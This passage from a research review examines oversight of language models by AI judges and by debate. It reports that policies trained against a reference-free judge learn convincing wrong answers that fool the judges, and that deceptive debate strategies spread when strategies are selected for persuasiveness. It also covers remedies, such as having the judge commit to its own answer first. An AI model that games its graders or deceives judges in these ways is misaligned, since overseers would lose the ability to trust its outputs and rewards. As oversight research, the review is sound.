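In this kind of training, the judge and the policy are the same model, so acceptance could rise because the judge becomes more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original model and had it judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The answers themselves had become more convincing. The frozen model's false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model.

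The 8B judge was the strictest at the start and the most lenient at the end. But Zhou measured these rates on only 128 problems, so the judge's final four-point lead in leniency amounts to three or four answers per run. Its early strictness didn't protect it, but these figures don't show that the strictness did any harm.

The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before. They were tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, so neither padding nor odd strings of symbols can explain the increase. Wang also found that accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones.

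Several of Zhou's runs showed no inflation:

- When the reward came from the answer key, the difference between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, and not the training method.
- On TruthfulQA, where the policy was right 89% of the time, acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy.
- With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The five runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance seems to decide whether a policy discovers what its judge will accept.

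### Which other judges accept the same errors

Zhou then showed the 4B policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training. The last column of the table shows Wang's fooled fraction, calculated from Zhou's figures. It measures how far training the policy moved each judge's false positive rate from its starting value towards 100%.

| Judge | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Fooled fraction |
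|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

Larger Qwen judges were fooled less often, but the 14B judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers, although training had only required the policy to satisfy a 4B judge. Training therefore put no particular pressure on the policy to make errors subtle enough to fool a larger judge. In 117 cases, the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all rejected the policy's answer before training and all accepted its wrong answer afterwards.

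Wang ran a similar test, showing Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that policies had learned to give against Qwen judges. For errors learned against the 1.5B judge, the fooled fraction was 0.05 with the smaller policy and −0.18 with the larger one. The negative value means Llama accepted fewer of these answers than of the policy's original wrong answers. For errors learned against the 3B and 7B judges, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36.

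Llama 3.2 3B was only slightly more accurate than the 1.5B Qwen judge on these policies' original answers, so greater accuracy is unlikely to explain why the errors failed to transfer. The policies trained against the weakest judge seem to have exploited its quirks, whereas those trained against stronger judges seem to have learned errors that are convincing more generally. This is the best evidence here that better judges fall for a different kind of error, but it isn't strong, because Wang tested only one other judge, the lowest value for the stronger judges is barely above 0.05, and the answers learned against the 7B judge include some correct ones that the program misread.

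### Why a visible answer sways the judge

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks. Plausibility and correctness usually go together, so such judges do well on ordinary answers. Training against the judge favours wrong answers that look right, and plausibility then stops being a reliable sign of correctness. If different judges find the same things plausible, errors that a policy learns to get past one judge will also get past the others.

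An experiment that involved no training fits this account. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests 14 judges on wrong answers with and without an explanation. An ordinary explanation reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive one reduced it by 12.5. Judges accepted answers they had called definitely incorrect 36% to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation gave the answer no support.

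Adding an explanation to wrong answers lowered rejection rates by about 20 points for open-source judges, but by only 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was present. Better judges may therefore be less easily swayed by plausibility, at least when no policy has trained against them.

Telling a judge to check more carefully doesn't reliably stop it from accepting wrong answers. Zhou instructed the 4B judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The judge had already seen the policy's answer when it began its own calculation, and the answer apparently influenced that calculation.

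A panel of judges also helps less than one might expect. Zhou required the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer before it passed. If their errors were independent, the panel's false positive rate would be the product of the three individual rates,

0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47.

The measured rate was 0.55 in that run and averaged 0.65 across three runs. Zhou proves that the rate can't fall below the product if every judge is more likely to accept more plausible-looking answers and the judges' errors are otherwise unrelated. The answers most likely to pass one judge are then also the most likely to pass the others.

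When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. The false positive rate of the 14B Qwen judge, which wasn't on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned to make errors that fool judges in general.

Shared plausibility can be only part of the explanation. Training against the 4B Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's false positive rate, and in Wang's work, errors learned against the weakest judge barely transferred to other judges. Policies learn some errors that fool many judges and others that fool only the judge they trained against.

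### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the policy's, and accept only if the two match. This puts a limit on the false positive rate. When the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by having reached the same wrong answer itself. Measured on the problems that the policy got wrong,

false positive rate = chance that the judge is wrong × chance that a wrong judge gives the policy's answer.

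The second factor can't exceed 1, so

false positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy.

The 4B judge solves about 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should be at most about 7% if it commits to its own answer before judging the policy's. The rate fell from 71.9% when the judge was told to check the policy's answer to 1.2% when it committed to its own first. The policy's answer was still in the prompt, so answering before judging seems to matter more than hiding the policy's answer. A Llama judge that committed to its own answer first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

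The rate was also 0.012 on the full test set when the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers. Dividing 0.012 by 0.07 suggests that when the judge was wrong, it made the same mistake as the policy about one time in six. Zhou also used this blind method as the reward during training. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

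Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the runs with Gemma policies, a judge that scored a visible answer could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048. The policies had to answer without their reasoning mode. The method worked in a setting where the judge was far better than the policy at solving problems, even when both were the same model.

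Few developers seem to use this protection. Gozel examined the default judge settings of eight widely used evaluation packages and found 24 where it would make sense for the judge to commit to an answer in advance. None of the 24 required this. Nine had the judge work out the solution step by step with the candidate answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

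The judge's ability matters again once it has to solve the problem. Zhou showed this with 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected the ones it considered correct. In one version, the judge had to sketch its own algorithm before scoring the programs. Zhou used unit tests to measure how far the judge's acceptance rate overstated the quality of its selections.

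Committing to its own solution first increased the 1.7B judge's overstatement from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. It reduced the 8B judge's overstatement from 0.38 to 0.23. The 14B judge also ended at 0.23, so increasing the size from 8B to 14B brought no further benefit. The improvement was smaller for programs than in mathematics, where the judge could compare two numbers. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge still has to decide whether they are equivalent, and the limit that held in mathematics does not apply.

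Gozel found the same dependence with a frontier judge. On the interval task, no program scored highly but failed once Opus had committed to its own solution, which happened to be correct. On a second task, converting written durations into numbers, Opus committed to a solution that accepted some malformed inputs. The number of programs that scored highly but failed rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. In one run, the search for high scores converged on the judge's mistake. The final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed 67% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own faulty solution.

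The limit has a weakness, because it depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. Suppose a judge solves 93 of 100 problems, and a policy learns to give the judge's answer to all 100. Only seven of the policy's answers are wrong, but the judge accepts all seven, so its false positive rate is 100%. The method still prevents the judge from accepting more than seven wrong answers in 100. But as a policy improves, a larger share of its remaining errors may be on problems that the judge can't solve either.

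Models also make the same mistakes more often than the one-in-six estimate suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Coincidental agreement is less likely on maths problems, which have many possible wrong answers.

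Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade the others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Having the judge commit to an answer first therefore creates a different problem when the policy is more capable than the judge, because the reward can discourage correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

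The method needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, such as a number or a choice from a list. Two good summaries of a report may share almost no sentences, so the judge can't infer a summary's quality from a mismatch with its own. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. Rubrics alone may not be enough, since the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit a judge that had a separate rubric for each request.

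### Whether models' mistakes become more alike

If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a better judge may be no better at catching the errors of a better policy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to test this. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

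similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and agree on a wrong option 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.65. If they actually agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

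Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both large question collections they used. Question difficulty didn't explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. The trend disappeared under one alternative measure, which compares the models' full probability distributions without adjusting for accuracy.

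Across nine judges and 39 other models, judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

Newer judges show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that the verdicts of nine frontier models contain only about as much information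 as two independent votes.

Some of the correlation between frontier judges could come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that correctly identifies the better answer appears to make the same error. If 4% to 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured error rate of 8% would still show a correlation of about 0.43 to 0.56. A small share of bad labels could therefore produce the result that Hossain and colleagues found.

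Their comparison of strong and weak judges is the most direct test of whether the two share blind spots. The errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. Given their average error rates of 11% and 34%, this means the open-weight judge was wrong on roughly 43% of the pairs that the frontier judge got wrong. The figure would be 100% if the open-weight judge missed everything the frontier judge missed, and 50% if it guessed at random.

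Weak judges therefore don't systematically fall for the errors that mislead strong ones, but they do only slightly better than guessing on those pairs, so their second opinions are more independent but not very informative. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of six frontier and five open-weight judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. No policy had trained against any of these panels, and Zhou's results suggest that their accuracy would fall if one did.

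## Debates in which the debaters know something the judge does not

A developer can have a second model challenge the answer instead of adding a second judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, each attacks the other's case, and the judge decides. According to the argument for debate, more skilled debaters should mislead the judge less often, even though both are trying to persuade.

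### Why skill might help the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models that are more capable than the people judging them. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to keep its story consistent with everything the judge might learn, while its opponent only needs to find one inconsistency. If the claim is true, the debater with the true answer benefits more when both debaters become more skilled. That would make c negative in the earlier equation for damage, because extra ability on the policy's side would reduce the damage.

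Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by a world-class program is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score to see who won.

They also give a mathematical example. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge can't count them all. Alice must also state how many there are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice and Bob repeat this with that half, and after 20 divisions a single number is left, which the judge can test.

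The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge that is a fast algorithm can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single submitted answer, and problems in the class PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. PSPACE includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly.

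The argument also holds only if the debaters are similarly strong. In the prime number example, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and a much stronger Alice might tell lies that he can't refute. The most important capability gap in this theory is therefore between the two debaters, and developers can close it by having a model debate a copy of itself. The judge's ability matters up to some threshold, beyond which only the debaters' ability limits the result. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are above that threshold.

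The central claim could fail if a judge holds a false belief so firmly that no argument changes it, if the refutation depends on concepts the judge doesn't understand, or if the truth rests on many weak pieces of evidence, so that no single exchange settles the question. It could also fail if the debaters have no evidence to show the judge. For example, they can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* questioned whether the claim holds outside subjects with easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

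In 2018, no language model could debate well, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters in their experiment more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the image. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it picked the right side 88.9% of the time.

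The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that gave a false impression. The easiest lies were that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

### Stories the judge hadn't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) applied this design to language models. The strongest model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models. The questions, from the reading comprehension test QuALITY, were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The researchers kept only questions that readers always answered correctly with unlimited time but mostly got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most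 tempting wrong one.

The debaters had a story that the judge could not read. Each debater could write up to 150 words per turn over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for the right answer half the time and could write up to 300 words per turn. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

Two methods made debaters more persuasive without training them. In the first, the debater wrote up to 32 drafts of an argument, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the one most likely to convince a judge. In the second, another model wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft, GPT-4 Turbo chose the most helpful, and the debater revised its argument. Choosing among drafts worked better. Like a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose without seeing the story both times.

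Twenty debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this help, then played a tournament. Each argued both sides of 291 questions and received an Elo rating based on its win rates. A debater won whenever the judge chose its answer, right or wrong, so the ratings measured only persuasiveness. To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

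The next table gives accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo debaters choosing from 16 drafts, the most heavily assisted debaters in the main comparison.

| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not having the story. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds.

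The main finding was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were less persuasive, although the persuasiveness ratings, which came from model judges, predicted this only roughly. GPT-4 Turbo was rated 141, an assisted version of Claude 2.1 was rated 79, and an assisted GPT-3.5 was rated −60. Yet people judged debates between Claude models about as accurately as debates between GPT-3.5 models, and they judged debates between GPT-4 Turbo models more accurately than either. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

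### Why the correct side gained more

Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage tended to grow with its overall rating. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the advantage, which is the model's rating on the correct side minus its rating on the wrong side. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points. Better drafts raised accuracy because they increased a debater's rating more on the correct side than on the wrong side. Adding 100 points to both ratings would have left accuracy unchanged.

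In consultancy, by contrast, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that post-training had already taught the models to argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, which left more room to improve at arguing for false ones. But the models had the same room to improve in debates, so the presence of an opponent probably explains the difference.

The human judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps by bringing out evidence a consultant would omit. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant could quote real passages that seemed to support its case and leave out those that contradicted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence but had no way of knowing whether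 any existed.

Both debaters have read the story, so each can quote a passage that the other leaves out. When judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was that the debater defending the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages. Better debaters make this mistake less often. Skill at searching the story helps the correct side more because the decisive passages usually support it. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones.

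However, the experiment put only light pressure on the judge. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts is far less optimisation than the million or more scored attempts that Liu and colleagues' policy made during training. All the debaters had also gone through post-training that encouraged honesty, and they sometimes conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. Such concessions make the judge look accurate without testing its judgement. Khan and colleagues reduced concessions by rewriting the instructions and using tempting wrong answers, but they acknowledge that debate might work less well with deceptive models.

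### Better judges gained more from debate

Khan and colleagues replayed the tournament with three judges. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill and distinguished most sharply between good and bad debaters. When a GPT-4 Turbo debater with 32 drafts faced a GPT-3.5 debater with eight, the stronger debater won 82% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 70% with GPT-3.5.

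Strong arguments were easier to write for true answers in these debates, so this sensitivity made better judges clearly more accurate. In consultancy, where a wrong answer could come with an equally good argument, better judges were hardly more accurate than weak ones. Similarly, combining several verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo on the same transcript raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points in debate and lowered it slightly in consultancy.

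According to Khan and colleagues, weaker judges were more easily misled by trivial aspects of one side's argument because they couldn't weigh a point against its rebuttal. Two of the study's results support this explanation. GPT-3.5 was the judge most affected by the order of the answers, as one would expect if it was often guessing. It also became less accurate when a debate went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy held up. Longer debates give a weak judge more irrelevant detail to react to, though they should help a judge that can follow the arguments.

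GPT-4 Turbo had some of the same weaknesses. It preferred longer arguments, so the researchers enforced strict word limits, and they had model judges read every debate in both orders. It also believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers revised its instructions to explain the quotation check more forcefully.

The drafts that persuaded one judge didn't always persuade another. When a model other than the judge chose among the drafts, accuracy rose less as the number of drafts increased. So some of the debaters' improvement was skill at persuading a particular judge, though the overall trend held for all three judges.

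### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results extend beyond QuALITY, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see: a QuALITY story, an encyclopaedia article or an expert's explanation of a difficult science question. In five others, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. These covered school and university subjects, maths word problems, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the difficult science questions without the explanations. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

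Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main experiment, choosing the best of four drafts in each round. Four models served as judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference |
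| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | better | worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference either.

Neither the capability gap nor the judge's own ability predicts these results alone. Debate did not help Gemma 7B, the judge furthest behind the debaters, on either type of task. It also did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, on tasks where the judge saw everything. A judge seems to benefit when it can follow the arguments and has something to learn from them. When the text was hidden, even a judge as capable as the debaters had something to learn.

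Judges did better in debate than in consultancy on both types of task, but consultancy is a low standard because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of questions where the text was hidden from the judge and 84% of text questions where the judge saw everything.

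Judges accepted the consultant's wrong choices about as often as its right ones. When the text was hidden from the judge, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would be 88% accurate but would accept every wrong answer. When a second model argued for the other answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones. That could be preferable when the judge supplies rewards, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

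To study persuasiveness, the researchers rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with four drafts, using opening statements only. All five were more persuasive on the correct side. But the relationship between a debater's rating and that advantage was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' results:

| Study and type of task | Correct side's advantage as debater rating rises | Judge accuracy as debater rating rises |
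|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | grows | rises strongly |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | seems to grow slightly | rises modestly |
| Kenton and colleagues, judge sees everything | no clear trend | changes little |

The debaters' ratings were also closer together when the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judge could work from the question itself, so it mattered less who was arguing. Choosing among four drafts improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy on either type of task. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because choosing among drafts is a rough substitute for training.

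### An information gap and a reasoning gap

The two types of task disadvantage the judge in different ways. A judge faces an information gap when it lacks a fact or document it could understand if shown, and a reasoning gap when it has all the material but can't work out what follows from it.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a captain in a story turned back because of a mutiny or a lack of fuel. One of them quotes a line in which the captain reads the fuel gauge and orders a return. The judge can understand this line as well as the debaters can, and the program confirms that it is in the story. If the debaters instead disagree about whether the fourth line of a proof follows from the third, the judge has had both lines from the start. Pointing to the fourth line may help by showing the judge where to look, but the judge still has to decide whether the step is valid.

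The hidden-text tasks are unusually favourable to debate because a program checks the debaters' quotations against the story. However skilled the debaters are, they can't pass off invented quotations as genuine. An opponent can also quote what a misleading debater leaves out. Neither protection helps a judge that can't follow the reasoning.

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judges were less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges who saw only quotations did better than those who saw quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues conclude that accuracy on QuALITY comes more from verification than from argument. They also doubt that people supervising much more capable models would have such a verification tool.

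Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, although they should matter most if false claims are easy to refute. Extra rounds didn't improve model judges' accuracy in either study's debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the debaters could settle most QuALITY questions with their opening statements.

The judges had the ability to answer the questions but not the text they needed. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the text, including Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debate. A reasoning gap is harder for developers to close because no document would give a judge the missing skill.

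Khan and colleagues also tried debates without hidden text. GPT-4 debaters didn't improve Claude 2's accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers suspected that weak judges limited these debates and recommended trying them again with newer models. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten tests than when it answered alone or reasoned step by step.

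The judges' mistakes differed too. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about formal logic that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, judges erred mainly because the debater arguing for the correct answer chose poor quotations. The comparison isn't exact, because the first judges were models and the second were people. It still fits the distinction between the two gaps, since more skilled debaters can choose better evidence but can't do much about a judge that ignores a sound refutation.

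These studies therefore support a narrow version of the claim that persuasive skill can help a weaker judge. A judge can cope with debaters who know much more than it does if it can check their evidence and an opponent can fill in what they leave out. Some practical tasks meet these conditions. If a judge of summaries hasn't read the long source document, for example, a program can still check quotations from it, but there is usually no similar check for a long proof.

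### What later work changed

Later experiments with hidden evidence mostly support Khan and colleagues' findings. In Rahman and colleagues' study of claims about COVID-19 and the climate, both model judges were more stable in debate than in consultancy, and the benefit was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker judge. GPT-4o was more affected by whether the correct debater spoke first.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debating strategies for persuasiveness on QuALITY, using models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They started with 35 written strategies in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they generally dropped the half that won least often and had a model write variations on the rest. Strategies selected only for winning helped judges on new questions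 at least as much as strategies selected for leading the judge to the right answer.

In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, a strategy's rating correlated with judge accuracy at 0.89. That figure probably overstates the relationship among competent debaters, because it includes strategies that the researchers bred to argue badly. In a run with 100 questions, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations. The experiment ended too soon to show whether judges would have become less accurate as deception spread.

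The larger change has been in how researchers interpret the hidden-text results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that some of the gains came from finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking of answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debaters had no privileged text. People still became more accurate, but most weaker model judges did not. Researchers have also begun to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which puts far more pressure on the judge than choosing among a few drafts does.

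## Debates in which the judge sees the same material

When a judge can read everything that the debaters can read, the debaters' only advantage is that they know more or reason better. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little benefit from debate in this situation. Two 2026 studies examined it with stronger models, and together they suggest why debate helps some judges and not others.

### A critic that is free to agree

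In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers to both. Programs had to pass hidden tests. The puzzles, from ARC-AGI-2, each give a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to infer the rule and use it to produce a new grid exactly.

The policy wrote one answer to each problem. The critic, a second copy of the same model, read the answer, decided whether to agree with it and gave its reasons. The two could then exchange rebuttals before a weaker judge from the same model family labelled the answer right or wrong.

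In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, the opponent must always object, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. In this set-up, the critic can agree or disagree, so its choice gives the judge evidence. A commenter on the post argued that this makes it closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate, and that oversight research should test the adversarial version.

The researchers mainly compared debate with consultancy, where the policy defended its own answer over several turns. They also tested two shorter formats. In one, the judge saw only the problem and the answer, as an ordinary reference-free judge does. In the other, it also saw the critic's first message but no rebuttals.

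### What 14 points of macro-F1 mean

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A second F1 score does the same for wrong answers, using the answers the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so wrong answers count as much as right ones even when they are less common.

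In one pairing, Qwen3.5 122B was the policy and critic, and Qwen3.5 35B was the judge. About 74 of every 100 programs were right. After consultancy, the judge accepted 16 of the 26 wrong programs and rejected three or four of the right ones. Its F1 was 0.88 for right programs and 0.51 for wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.69. After a debate, the judge accepted 9 of the wrong programs and rejected about as many right ones as before. The two F1 scores rose to 0.92 and 0.74, and macro-F1 rose to 0.83.

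A 14-point gain in macro-F1 therefore corresponds here to between 7 and 8 points of accuracy. The false positive rate fell from about 61% to 33%, which matters more when the verdicts serve as rewards.

| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (policy, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
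| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

The three large gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The other two results are compatible with no effect, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

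The gap in solving skill doesn't predict which judges benefited from debate. The gap was 9 points for both the larger Qwen pairing, where debate helped, and the gpt-oss pairing, where debate didn't help. The judge's own solving skill doesn't predict the benefit either, at least across tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles, yet it gained as much from debate as a judge that solved 65% of its programming problems.

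The size of the Qwen gain depended partly on instructions telling the judge to distrust the policy's defence and build its own test. When the researchers removed these instructions, the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. They treat this lower figure as more reliable.

The commenter also pointed out that a judge can raise its macro-F1 just by giving more balanced verdicts. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts at the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so balance explains only about one of the original 14 points.

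In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad-level maths problems. Debate again beat consultancy with the larger Qwen pairing (0.69 to 0.54), and this time also with gpt-oss (0.75 to 0.68). Debate had now beaten consultancy in five of eight tests. But the gpt-oss judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so consultancy had lowered its score and debate only restored it. Qwen3 4B did better with the answer alone (0.63) than after a debate (0.58).

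This method is also poorly suited to maths, for a reason Elasky and colleagues gave earlier. Their models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic can then correctly point out a bad step even though the final answer, which is all the judge has to assess, is right.

### What the critic contributes

Debate can fail even when checking an answer is easier than producing one, though researchers often hope that this difference will make debate work. In all five original pairings, the stronger model was better at checking than at solving, yet debate failed in two of them. Elasky and colleagues propose the stricter condition that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone.

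The next table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's score is calculated from the study's error counts, with the critic's decision to agree or disagree counted as a verdict.

| Judge | Judge sees only the answer | Critic | Judge also sees the critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
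| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

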